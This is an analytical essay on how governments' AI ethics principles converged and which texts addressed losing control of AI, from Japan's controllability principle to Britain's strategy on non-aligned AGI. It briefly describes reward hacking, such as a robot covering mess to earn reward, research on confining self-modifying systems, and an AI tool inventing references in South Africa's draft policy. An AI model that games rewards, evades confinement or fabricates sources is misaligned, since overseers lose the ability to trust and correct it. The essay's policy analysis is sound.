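The method is called process tracing. The researcher lists what each explanation predicts and checks the evidence against tests of different strength. Failing a "hoop" test rules an explanation out, but passing it proves little. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be hard to explain any other way. A "doubly decisive" test rules an explanation out if it fails and strongly supports it if it passes. For this test, Harrison looked for a direct American statement that the country had aligned itself with the EU for the reason in question.

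Harrison found no such statement for any mechanism, and no sign of coercion. Learning failed the test because no American document treated the EU's approach as a proven success. Emulation and competition passed because of smoking-gun evidence. The evidence for emulation was the growing attention in American documents to risks, rights and ethical values, and the evidence for competition was the argument that public trust would speed up the use of AI and so help the economy.

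Neither finding is conclusive, because American officials could have written the same things without any European example. Human rights and public trust are old themes in American policy. One of Harrison's main pieces of evidence for competition is a 2019 plan in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, warned that American firms would lose ground if they did not help to write international AI standards. That is a reason to shape the rules before others do, and only indirectly a reason to adopt the EU's.

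The paper also overlooks a source inside the US government. Harrison describes Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, as the first set of ethical principles that the United States published. But the Department of Defense had adopted its five principles ten months earlier. The order calls on federal agencies to make their AI "responsible and traceable", two of the Pentagon's headings, and to keep mechanisms to "disengage, or deactivate" systems that depart from their intended use. Those verbs come from the Pentagon's "governable" principle. The principles in the EU guidelines contain no such phrase, so the order's most distinctive clause on control probably came from within the US government.

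The OECD's influence is another rival explanation. The United States approved the OECD principles in May 2019, and NIST noted this in its plan that summer. Harrison treats the OECD text as partly European because four of its five principles match the EU's and the European Commission later claimed to have influenced it. But the OECD committee approved its draft before the EU group published its final guidelines, and American delegates took part in the OECD's work. If both the United States and the EU helped write the OECD principles, later American use of them is poor evidence that one followed the other.

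Some contact is well documented, though. In an October 2021 paper on AI risk, NIST named the EU guidelines, the OECD principles and the executive order as the policy texts behind its list of characteristics. From 2021, American and European officials also met in a joint Trade and Technology Council, which published a shared list of AI terms in 2023, so the two sides were partly writing the vocabulary together.

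Governments also used similar words for different purposes. In a November 2020 memorandum, the White House budget office gave federal agencies ten principles for regulating AI, including fairness, transparency and safety, as well as flexibility and the weighing of costs and benefits. It also told agencies to avoid any action that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". By then the EU was preparing a binding law.

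Harrison acknowledges that the paper relies entirely on documents, may overstate emulation, and can't detect the influence of other countries. Its chronology is useful, but the evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the paper draws. The two sides' vocabularies grew closer, but the published texts don't establish why.

### Malta's copy of the EU guidelines

Malta followed the EU text far more closely. Its government appointed a taskforce to write a national strategy and announced a public consultation on an ethical framework that the taskforce's legal and ethical group had devised. The draft came out on 9 August 2019, four months after the EU guidelines, and the final version followed that autumn.

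The framework, *Malta: Towards Trustworthy AI* (Malta.AI Taskforce, 2019), names the EU guidelines and the OECD Recommendation as its "foundation". Its four principles are the EU's, in the same order: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. "Explicability" is an especially clear sign of the EU's influence, because it is an unusual word that the OECD did not use. The EU group took it from AI4People, and Malta took it from the EU group, all in about a year.

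Malta also copied sentences from the EU group, with some changes. The EU group wrote that people dealing with AI must keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves", and Malta's principle on autonomy repeats sixteen words of that sentence but leaves out its reference to taking part in democracy. The copying is clearest in the EU group's list of things that AI systems should not do to people without justification: "subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd". Malta kept the list but changed "herd" to "nudge".

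The Maltese drafters also considered the Asilomar principles, the Montreal declaration and the IEEE's work, three of the six lists that AI4People had combined. The Asilomar principles warn about self-improving AI, yet the Maltese framework sorts the risks of AI into bias, transparency, performance, explainability and resilience. None of these categories covers a system that reliably achieves the wrong objective, because "performance" refers to a system's failure to achieve its objectives precisely and consistently, and "resilience" concerns corruption and attack.

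The Malta.AI Taskforce observed that the results of AI depend on "the objectives and goals it is given" and on its safeguards, and asked developers to consider human well-being when they set goals. This is sound advice against goal misspecification, though it assumes that developers will recognize a bad goal.

The taskforce consulted SingularityNET, a company whose founders promote artificial general intelligence (AGI). Lovin Malta, a local news site, reported that critics had complained of the taskforce's "fascination" with AGI. The site thought the critics probably meant these consultations, since the taskforce's vision document did not mention AGI. If the company discussed AGI with the taskforce, that did not lead to a principle about controlling it.

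Malta had several reasons to copy the guidelines. As an EU member it already had to respect the fundamental rights they rest on, but the guidelines were voluntary. The government wanted to "align with emerging international standards", which suggests emulation. It also planned what it called the world's first national certificate for AI systems, to give firms "valuable recognition in the marketplace". A certificate built on European wording would mean more to customers elsewhere in Europe, so competition probably played a part too.

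The vocabulary of the EU's 2019 guidelines has lasted in Malta. The country consulted on a revised strategy from November 2025 to February 2026, according to the Ministry for the Economy, Enterprise and Strategic Projects' *Realignment of the National AI Strategy* (2025). *National AI Strategy and Vision Realignment*, from the MDIA, which carries out the strategy, summarises principles that still include "human agency and oversight" and "technical robustness", both headings from the EU guidelines.

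### Who held the pen

Consultants may have influenced Malta's AI principles, but this has not been proven. The national strategy, *Malta: The Ultimate AI Launchpad* (2019), lists the ten members of the legal and ethical group that wrote the principles, but not their employers. Two of them, Cathey Cobey and Frith Tweedie, appear to be specialists who then worked for the consultancy EY, in Canada and New Zealand. The list doesn't show whether the government paid EY, whether the two were volunteers, or who drafted which passage.

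The roles of donor and consultant are clearer in Mexico's case. The British embassy commissioned *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico* with British aid money, and the British consultancy Oxford Insights and the Mexican firm C Minds wrote it, working with the Mexican government. The report appeared in June 2018, before the EU expert group had published anything and before the OECD's experts had met, so it can't be a copy of either text. Mexico changed government that December, and the report never became a lasting national strategy.

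Germany was the donor in Rwanda and Ghana. Its development ministry launched the programme "AI for All – FAIR Forward" in 2019, and the German development agency GIZ runs it. GIZ and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, supported the ministries that prepared Rwanda's national AI policy and Ghana's draft strategy for 2023 to 2033. Rwanda's cabinet approved the policy in 2023. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, also helped with Ghana's draft.

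These credits show who took part and, for the German programme, who paid for it, but not who wrote any particular phrase. Ministry staff may have written the principles and asked the advisers for comments, or the advisers may have supplied a first draft that officials adapted. Paid help also does not in itself amount to coercion.

Some governments told the OECD that they lacked the knowledge and technical skill to put its principles into practice, or the money to develop policy. Suggestions for the OECD's next steps included helping to draft AI policies and reviewing existing ones. A ministry with three officials working on AI will find it much easier to adapt a respected text than to write one from scratch, whether or not it hires outside help.

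### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO offered another ready-made text that reached far more countries. Its 193 member states, including China, Russia and most African countries, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. Few of the African countries had any part in writing the OECD principles. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time, having left in 2018, and rejoined in 2023.

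Twenty-four experts appointed by UNESCO wrote the first draft in 2020, and governments then negotiated the text. One of the experts was Constanza Gómez Mont, the founder of C Minds, which had co-written the report for Mexico. At least one consultancy project therefore shared a drafter with an intergovernmental text, though in this case the consultancy project came first.

Several of the Recommendation's ten principles have familiar headings: "transparency and explainability", "fairness and non-discrimination", "safety and security". The heading "human oversight and determination" combines a term the EU group favoured with one from the OECD. UNESCO's text goes further than either in some areas, with principles on proportionality and public awareness, and long chapters on culture, gender and the environment.

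It is firmer about human responsibility for control than about the technology. People may sometimes hand control to an AI system for efficiency, but they remain responsible and should not cede life-and-death decisions to it. These rules cover what people should delegate, so they would bar a hospital from letting software alone decide whom to treat, but they offer little help with a system that has gone beyond what anyone delegated to it. The oversight clause, like the OECD's override clause, only partly passes the test for wrong goals and resistance to correction.

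UNESCO also spreads its vocabulary through readiness assessments. In 2023 it published a method for assessing how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation. Local researchers or consultants answer a long questionnaire about the country's laws, society, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure, then write a report advising the government. Chile went through this process early and revised its national AI policy in 2024.

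An assessment like this can make policies more alike even if nobody copies a sentence. If the questionnaire covers national rules on transparency, bias and data protection, a ministry in a country without rules on bias has an obvious gap to fill, and UNESCO's text is the nearest model. The ministry is unlikely to notice a gap that the questionnaire doesn't cover. The assessments would therefore tend to pass on the Recommendation's omissions as well as its strengths.

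### Whether consultants caused the convergence

In the best-documented cases, the G20, NATO and Britain drew directly on other official texts, so the borrowing can be explained without consultants. The main vocabulary was already in place by the end of 2019, before GIZ and The Future Society had helped to write anything for Rwanda or Ghana.

Consultants could still have carried that vocabulary to later countries, which is the more plausible version of the claim. Even the most suggestive example, Malta, doesn't establish this. Its text is very close to the EU's and EY staff may have helped to write it, but Malta's government had announced that it would follow the EU guidelines, which were public. Either an EY lawyer or a Maltese civil servant could have copied the matching sentences.

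Better evidence of an adviser's influence would be a phrase that appears in the strategies of two countries with the same adviser but not in the EU, OECD or UNESCO texts. Rwanda and Ghana are good places to look because the same agency and the same non-profit helped both. If a distinctive sentence appeared in both strategies and in an earlier paper by the adviser, it would be hard to explain without that influence.

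If the claim were right, governments that wrote their own texts would also have produced something different, and some did, to a degree. Britain made the right to contest a decision a principle and dropped the OECD's principle on growth. The White House added one on costs and benefits. These changes reflect domestic law and politics, but they leave most of the shared list intact. A count across many countries, such as the coding of 74 national strategies, is a better guide to how common such differences are than a few well-known cases. In the cases here, outside advisers look more like one of several ways the shared language spread than the reason the texts agree.

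The influence of advisers also does not explain why the principles omit loss of control. Neither Britain's principles nor Malta's mention AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. The governments that borrowed from the EU and the OECD in 2019 would have had to add the subject themselves, because the texts they used omitted it or barely mentioned it.

### South Africa's withdrawn draft

Officials sometimes have trouble accounting for the sources of their own text, as happened in South Africa in 2026. The communications department published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it sixteen days later after confirming that its reference list included works that do not exist. An AI tool had apparently invented them. Malatsi said the fake references were more than a technical matter because they had damaged the credibility of the whole draft.

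The text had gone through an unusually long review. The department held a summit in April 2024 and published a framework that August, which received 32 submissions. The draft then passed an official assessment of its social and economic impact, senior civil servants across government agreed to it, and cabinet approved it on 25 March 2026. Evidently nobody at any of these stages had checked whether the sources were real. The department suspended four officials while two law firms investigated.

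False references make it harder to trace where a policy came from. The copied mistakes in Venezuela's tax legislation pointed to Mexico as the source, but an invented reference suggests that the drafters relied on research that does not exist. A citation in a policy document is now weaker evidence of influence than it was in 2019, unless someone has checked that the cited work exists and contains the borrowed idea.

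The episode also suggests a new way for policies to become alike. Language models learn from large collections of text that include many AI strategies, so an official who asks one for a set of AI principles is likely to get the usual list. Two ministries could then publish nearly the same sentences without being in contact, sharing a consultant or reading the same document. This may already be happening, but the South African case doesn't prove it. The fake references show that someone used an AI tool for the bibliography, but people could have written the rest of the document without one.

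Much of the draft was specific to South Africa. It rested on Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy that stresses people's dependence on one another. It proposed an insurance fund, modelled on the country's Road Accident Fund, for people harmed by AI when nobody can establish who is liable. It also promised to use AI to preserve and translate the country's twelve official languages. But the draft used the familiar terms too, including "human-centred" deployment, transparency, accountability and meaningful human oversight. It sorted AI systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does, and called for a national AI safety institute that would work with similar bodies abroad. Governments had begun to set up such institutes only in late 2023.

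## Governments that wrote about control of AI before 2023

Officials in six places wrote about AI that people cannot control, or that has the wrong goals, well before the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Japan raised the issue of control with the G7 in 2016, and American, European, Californian, Chinese and British texts followed over the next five years. Several were in English and free to download, so drafters elsewhere could easily have found them.

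### Japan's principle of controllability

In April 2016 the G7's technology ministers met in Takamatsu. The host, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gave them a one-page *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* with eight principles. The third was "controllability", which meant ensuring that humans could control AI systems connected to networks. The ministry listed it separately from security, which it defined as robustness and dependability, and from safety, which it defined as avoiding danger to people's lives and bodies. It evidently thought that a robust system could still be hard to control.

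The ministry also suggested using the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as a reference, so it had an OECD-style text in mind two years before the OECD agreed to form its expert group.

Tsuchiya (2018) wrote in slides for a UN forum that the ministry then set up an advisory conference of experts to assess the risks of networked AI and contribute to international talks. The experts finished draft guidelines in July 2017, according to the ministry's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The draft's nine principles still included controllability.

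The voluntary 2017 guidelines advised developers to test a system in a closed setting, such as a laboratory, before release. They also advised developers to consider whether people, or other trustworthy AI systems, could effectively supervise the system and respond to trouble by shutting it down, disconnecting it from networks or repairing it. A note gave reward hacking as an example of what the tests should look for, and described it as a system formally achieving its goal while defeating its developers' intentions.

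The guidelines therefore pass the first section's test for wrong goals. They ask developers to find out whether a shutdown would work, although they don't describe a system that resists correction. The OECD's 2024 override clause recommends much the same measures but doesn't ask anyone to check that they work.

Most of Japan's other principles have counterparts in the OECD text of 2019. Transparency, security, safety and accountability appear in its headings, and privacy and human dignity come under human-centred values. The text covers controllability only with the vague phrase "capacity for human determination".

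The OECD had chances to hear about controllability. It held a conference on AI with the Japanese ministry in Paris in October 2017. Masahiko Tominaga, a senior official at the ministry, named loss of control as a risk that needed international discussion, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (2018). The two Japanese professors on the OECD expert group, Susumu Hirano and Osamu Sudo, had taken part in the ministry's conference. The published documents don't show whether anyone proposed controllability to the OECD group or objected to it.

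By 2019 Japan itself was moving towards the shared vocabulary. The Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, published that March, refers to the EU expert group's draft guidelines in its discussion of how to define AI. None of its seven principles is headed "controllability".

### Two American documents of October 2016

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a general report on AI, and a companion research plan. The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The report described the fear that AI systems could design ever more intelligent successors until machines were beyond human understanding or control, and concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

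One of the Council's reasons was timing. It agreed with what it called the consensus among private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. In the covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, wrote that it was very unlikely to arrive within 20 years. Their confidence is hard to reconcile with a survey cited in the report, in which half the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040, only 24 years after the report.

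The Council also argued that the right policies for the near future were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should tackle existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on longer-term ones. This argument is reasonable for testing and security, which help with both biased systems and systems that don't follow instructions, but it is weaker for measures that make sense only if advanced AI might be coming, such as watching for signs of it.

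The Council nevertheless recommended watching for signs by tracking milestones and reporting on them to senior officials. Researchers had suggested milestones such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housework, and a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then transfer that skill to translating Chinese into French or writing poetry in Russian. Ten years after the report, a single language model does all these language tasks.

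The Council was much more sympathetic to concerns about wrong goals in ordinary machines. Its section on safety and control quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at one of the Council's workshops. The paper describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns rewards when it sees no mess. The robot could earn them by cleaning, but also by switching off its vision or covering up the mess. The Council treated this as a practical engineering problem. Two years later, by contrast, the EU expert group raised loss of alignment only for a distant AGI.

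NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published the *National AI R&D Strategic Plan*. The plan lists "goal misspecification" among the main challenges for AI safety, explaining that the goals people program may not match the ones they intend. The list cites a 2015 presentation on the Defense Department's plans for autonomy, so the idea was already familiar in military research.

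Under the heading "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", NITRD considered systems that might substantially rewrite their own software. It called for research on four subjects:

- Self-monitoring: designs that check whether a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals.
- Confinement: ways to stop a system from getting out while people are evaluating it.
- Value learning: methods by which a system could infer what its users want.
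- Stable values: frameworks that provably survive when a system modifies itself.

The last of these addresses the same problem as the EU draft's "goal-permanence". Confinement became a practical problem with the OpenAI incidents of 2026.

The sources NITRD cited included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from AGI, and a paper on research priorities that accompanied an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. Advocates had also written directly to the White House, which received 161 responses to a public request for information. MIRI, a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, discusses the responses about safety in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

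The plan set out what research agencies should fund but placed no demands on companies. Its framework lasted through a 2019 revision and into the US government's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), which reaffirms eight strategies, including the one on safety and security. But American officials used other material when they wrote principles, and neither the Pentagon's five principles nor the executive order of December 2020 mentions goal misspecification.

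### How the European Parliament shortened a warning

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, presented a draft resolution on robots to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. The draft, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), said in its preamble that AI could surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades". If people failed to prepare, it warned, this could threaten humanity's capacity "to control its own creation" and perhaps humanity's survival.

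The European Parliament cut one recital of its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) from 63 words in the draft to 16 in the final resolution. The final version states only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term". It doesn't mention control or survival, so a reader could take it as good news.

The amendments that members proposed in October 2016 show who wanted what.

| Members | Proposed change to the recital |
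| --- | --- |
| Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg | Delete it |
| Axel Voss | Remove everything about preparation, control, destiny and survival |
| Angel Dzhambazki | Keep the warning, but refer to close monitoring and "some future point" |
| Notis Marias | Keep the warning, but say AI could surpass people "to some degree" |
| Mady Delvaux | Keep the warning, but change "a few decades" to "a long-term perspective" |

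The final wording has the longer horizon that Delvaux had offered as a concession, but it omits the warning, as Voss wanted. The committee made the change before the full Parliament debated the text, since the short recital already appears in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), dated 27 January. Parliament adopted the resolution three weeks later by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

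Members gave no reasons in the European Parliament's list of amendments. But Schaake and van Miltenburg, both Dutch liberals, also wanted to replace a recital on physical safety and hacking with one telling developers to build in security and ethics and accept legal liability. The final text includes their replacement. They seem to have wanted the resolution to focus on its main subject, who pays when a robot causes harm. The committee also dropped the draft's reference to robots that might become "self-aware". These changes look like a general effort to make the text less speculative, and nothing in the amendments suggests that companies asked for them.

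The final resolution is stronger than the draft in other ways. In it, members called it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times" and asked for research into AI's possible long-term risks. Its annex includes a model licence under which designers should build in kill switches. But members wanted legislation to cover developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, a period that would exclude a danger several decades away, however serious.

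In the resolution, the European Parliament also based its ethical framework on beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. It added a separate principle of transparency, under which people should always be able to learn the reasons for an important decision made with AI. The five-part list that AI4People produced in 2018 is close to this one. Both lists draw on medical ethics, so AI4People may not have taken its list from the Parliament. But the combination was in an official EU text 22 months before the expert group published its draft.

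### California's endorsement of the Asilomar principles

The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), a resolution, reproduces the whole Asilomar list, including the long-term items, most of which the EU group's principles left out. The resolution passes the test for wrong goals because it keeps every principle.

Kevin Kiley, a Republican assemblyman, led the effort behind the California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018). The resolution lists 73 of the state's 120 legislators as sponsors. The Assembly passed it in June 2018 and the Senate in August. The Senate vote was unanimous, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

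Such broad support is less impressive because the resolution created no duty, budget or agency. Legislators only expressed support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI and public policy. They justified this by pointing to the more than 1,200 AI researchers who had endorsed the list. The legislators had no results to cite, so emulation explains the decision better than learning does.

Five years later the Assembly voted 74 to 0 for the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), another resolution supporting the same principles, and the Senate referred it to a committee. Assembly staff described it as "virtually identical" to the first and considered the principles as relevant as ever. ChatGPT had come out in between, but legislators had no reason to change the text because the Asilomar principles already covered much more capable AI.

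### What "controllable" means in the Chinese texts

China published three relevant texts between 2019 and 2021. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by the science ministry and the city government, released the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019. It did so jointly with universities, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The text had official support, but no ministry issued it.

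Under one of these principles, developers should keep improving the maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability of AI systems. Another, on long-term planning, encourages continuing research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. The drafters did not explain those risks, but they made the subject a principle within weeks of the EU group moving it to a footnote.

An expert committee under China's science ministry published eight national principles for AI governance on 17 June 2019. One is that AI should be "safe and controllable", and another commits China to studying and anticipating the risks of more advanced AI. Eight days earlier, China had joined the other G20 members in supporting principles that included neither. It was evidently willing to put more about control in its own text than it had asked for in an international one.

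The Beijing and national texts probably both contain the passage on future AI because they had a drafter in common. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the work on the Beijing principles and sat on the national committee. He had also co-written a comparison of existing AI principles in 2018, so he would have known the Asilomar list.

The same national committee issued ethical norms for AI in September 2021, which include the clearest Chinese statement on control from the period. Under the norms, people should be able to decline an AI service, leave an interaction and halt a system's operation at any time, and AI should always remain under human control.

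"Controllable" can mean under the control of the people operating a system or of the state, depending partly on the text. The Chinese phrase *anquan kekong*, translated as "safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable", was common in technology policy before anyone applied it to AI ethics. In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to buy more "secure and controllable" equipment, and suppliers faced demands to hand over source code. Foreign companies and governments objected, and the regulator suspended the rules in 2015. The phrase there referred to Chinese institutions' control over technology, particularly foreign technology.

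The State Council, China's cabinet, used "controllable" in a wider sense in its AI development plan of July 2017, which called for the "safe, reliable and controllable development" of AI. In that phrase, the government wants to control the development of a whole industry. A ministry could do that by licensing companies, even if their engineers could not reliably stop a particular program.

The ethics texts are mostly about the systems themselves. The Beijing principles list controllability with the engineering terms reliability and robustness. The national principles also call for systems that others can audit and supervise, in the same clause as controllability. This suggests that operators would control the systems and inspectors would check on the operators. In China, many of those inspectors would work for the state. The ethical norms of 2021 clearly give control to the people who use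 or run a system.

So the word covers both kinds of control, and drafters had little reason to choose between them. A government that expects to supervise companies closely will want those companies to be able to stop their own systems. The two could conflict if officials wanted a system to keep running and its operators wanted to stop it, but the texts don't address this case. Like most clauses on human oversight, they also assume that a system will stop when someone tries to halt it.

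### Britain and non-aligned AGI

The UK government published its *National AI Strategy* on 22 September 2021, three days before China's ethical norms came out. In a section called "The longer term", the government said it "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes that such an AI would bring. A non-aligned AI is one whose goals differ from those of the people it should serve. Few other governments had used such specific language about AGI in a national strategy.

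The commitments that followed applied to government departments. The Office for AI, a joint unit of the business and digital ministries, would coordinate work across government to assess long-term safety and risks. Officials would work with the security services to treat AI, including more general AI, as a top-level security issue. The government promised to track progress in AI more precisely and quickly, much as the White House had planned in 2016.

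None of this was guidance for companies on how to design or test a system. The strategy was a command paper, which ministers present to Parliament but which doesn't become law. When the government wrote principles for regulators eighteen months later, it left out non-aligned AGI. The same administration considered the risk serious enough for national security planning but did not ask the medicines regulator or the financial regulator to consider it. That division makes some sense, since neither regulator could do much about AGI. But a program like the complaints program can pursue the wrong target without general intelligence, and an existing regulator could deal with it.

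### Who wrote these texts and who copied them

| Text | Drafters | What they wanted done about control | Later use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan, 2017 | Ministry's expert conference | Developers test systems and check that shutdown works | OECD text has most of the other headings |
| US research plan, 2016 | Federal research officials | Agencies fund research | Revised in 2019 and 2023 |
| European Parliament, 2017 | Legal affairs committee | Human control at all times; research | No known copy of the recital |
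| California, 2018 | Legislators, using the Asilomar list | Legislature supports the principles | Assembly repeated it in 2023 |
| China, 2021 | Science ministry's expert committee | People can halt a system at any time | Followed the committee's 2019 principles |
| Britain, 2021 | Office for AI and two ministries | Departments assess long-term risk | Absent from the 2023 principles |

Most of these documents were of a kind that other governments rarely copy. A research plan covers one country's spending, a national strategy covers its own departments, and the European Parliament was addressing the Commission. But Japan's guidelines, the Chinese texts and the list that California endorsed were lists of principles that anyone could have borrowed, so the type of document is only part of the explanation.

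The drafters in these six places were also not fully independent of one another. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a source for the Japanese guidelines and both American documents. California copied the Asilomar list, and Zeng almost certainly knew it. Galton's warning about duplicate copies therefore applies to the documents that discussed control as well as to the principles that left it out. A small group of researchers supplied much of what officials wrote about control, and governments without links to that group were less likely to come across its ideas.

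The passages on control hardly spread from one government to another. China's national committee built on its own earlier work, and California used a charity's list. Japan came closest to exporting its principle, but the word "controllability" was gone by the time the principle reached the OECD. A ministry that copied California's resolution in 2019 would have had principles on alignment and self-improving AI, but Malta, Britain and the G20 took theirs from the EU or the OECD.

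## What counts across hundreds of documents show

The six places whose officials wrote about control before 2023 may be rare exceptions, or there may be many more. Counting topics across large collections of AI documents is a better way to find out than reading the famous ones, and several research teams have done this. They found wide agreement on a few words and much less on what those words require. Their counts are less informative about AGI and loss of control, because most of the teams had no category for either.

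### The words that recur

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies, charities and professional bodies, published up to April 2019. They tagged passages by hand and grouped the tags into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy. Only 26 of the documents came from government agencies or intergovernmental bodies, so these figures describe AI ethics guidelines in general better than they describe government ones.

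*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) summarises two smaller studies from 2020 that produced similar lists. In one, *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld and colleagues coded 36 prominent documents, 13 of them from governments, and found eight themes. In the other, Thilo Hagendorff reviewed just over 20 documents that he considered relevant to the international debate.

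| Principle | Jobin and colleagues | Fjeld and colleagues | Hagendorff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 68% |
| Fairness or justice | 81% | 100% | 77% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 97% | 77% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 77% |

The figures for privacy differ most, perhaps because Fjeld and colleagues chose prominent documents, which may cover more of the usual subjects. Each team also defined its categories differently. Corrêa and colleagues examined 200 documents from 37 countries and identified 17 principles, so the number of principles depends partly on who sorts them.

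In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) compared documents from governments and intergovernmental bodies, non-profits and companies. They scored 112 documents, published between January 2016 and July 2019, on 25 topics, giving 0 for an omitted topic, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a proper discussion. The 54 public-sector documents covered 16.6 topics on average, against 15.5 for non-profits and 12 for companies. Some of that gap is due to length, since the average company document had 14 pages and the average public-sector one 39. Governments also gave more attention to jobs and economic growth, while companies favoured problems that they could present as technically fixable, such as bias.

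Two studies looked only at governments. *Mapping Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy Landscape* (Saheb, 2024) analysed 57 policy documents from 24 countries using topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The analysis produced 19 topics, including data protection, algorithmic bias and the safety of self-driving cars. Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national strategies by hand, including updated versions. Of these, 71 supported national AI research and 68 named ethical AI use as a principle.

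Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with regional ones. The two matched most closely in Africa, where the African Union's strategy lacked only two of the national goals they found. They suggest that governments with little AI expertise may have used the regional text as a template, though the comparison doesn't show which text came first.

These studies confirm one another less than they seem to, because they share many documents. In *Mapping AI Ethics*, a 2024 study, Gornet, Delarue and colleagues tabulated the overlaps. Jobin and colleagues' collection included all but three of Hagendorff's documents and more than half of those that Fjeld and colleagues used. Gornet and colleagues' own collection has 436 documents, all of which had already appeared in an earlier study or inventory. Galton's warning about duplicate copies therefore applies to the research as well as to the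 principles.

### One word, many requirements

Transparency is a good example of agreement on a word. Jobin and colleagues found it in 73 of 84 documents, more than any other principle, and Schiff and colleagues ranked it among the top five of the 25 topics they scored. Gornet and colleagues found the theme in 257 of 436 documents, or 59%.

Some of this agreement comes from how the terms were grouped. Jobin and colleagues put eight terms under transparency, including explainability, disclosure, communication and "showing". The EU group's "explicability" counts towards the transparency total, and so would the OECD's "explainability". Most documents about technology will include something from a category that broad.

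The documents differ on what an organisation should disclose. Some of the guidelines Jobin and colleagues reviewed call for source code, while others call for details of how data is used, the limits of a system, the evidence for using AI, who is responsible, or how much money has been invested. Most present transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, but some cite legal reasons or the need to win trust, and a few connect it with democracy. Data protection authorities and non-profits tend to propose audits, whereas companies tend to propose technical solutions. One guideline suggests that AI need not be understandable as long as it meets the public's expectations.

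Government documents use "transparency" even more broadly. In the topic that Saheb labelled "transparency, trust and accountability", one proposal would have companies report every year on how they deal with harmful content. These reports would show how a company behaves without explaining how an algorithm reached a decision.

The city office with the complaints program could meet several of these demands without revealing the program's main fault. It could tell residents that they are dealing with AI, publish the source code and give an accurate reason for closing each case. Residents would be much more likely to spot the problem if the office also published the program's target and the number of complaints it closed without an answer. Both kinds of disclosure are called transparency, so a high count for that word doesn't show how many documents require disclosures that would expose a wrong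 goal.

Faveri and Bhasin found a similar gap in national strategies, which they call "divergence-within-convergence". Nearly all of the 74 strategies endorse ethical AI, but fewer than 35 mention respect for human dignity, fewer than 30 encourage public consultation, and only 23 include human rights among their goals. They warn that ethical language without such commitments could amount to ethics washing. The 51 strategies that don't list human rights as a goal may still include them as a principle, which the codebook counts separately.

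### What "safety" means in three jurisdictions

In January 2026 Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure differences in meaning directly. They used official texts from the EU, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act and an American executive order. They moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which words appeared together. Then they calculated how strongly each pair was associated:

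score(a, b) = ln[p(ab) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))] ÷ −ln p(ab)

Here p(a) and p(b) are the shares of windows containing each word, and p(ab) is the share containing both. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always do.

The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts, with a score of 0.52, and "robustness" in the American texts, at 0.38. In the Chinese texts, the closest word to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability", at 0.24. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three are governing different things under one name. The EU treats AI as a product that needs certification, the United States as an engineered system that has to perform reliably, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order.

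The counts behind these scores vary widely. If the window moves one word at a time, as the figures suggest, a word that occurs once will appear in 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in 15 American windows, so the American result seems to come from a single use of the word. "Stability" appears in 135 Chinese windows, or about nine uses, and "health" appears in 975 European windows, or at least 65 uses.

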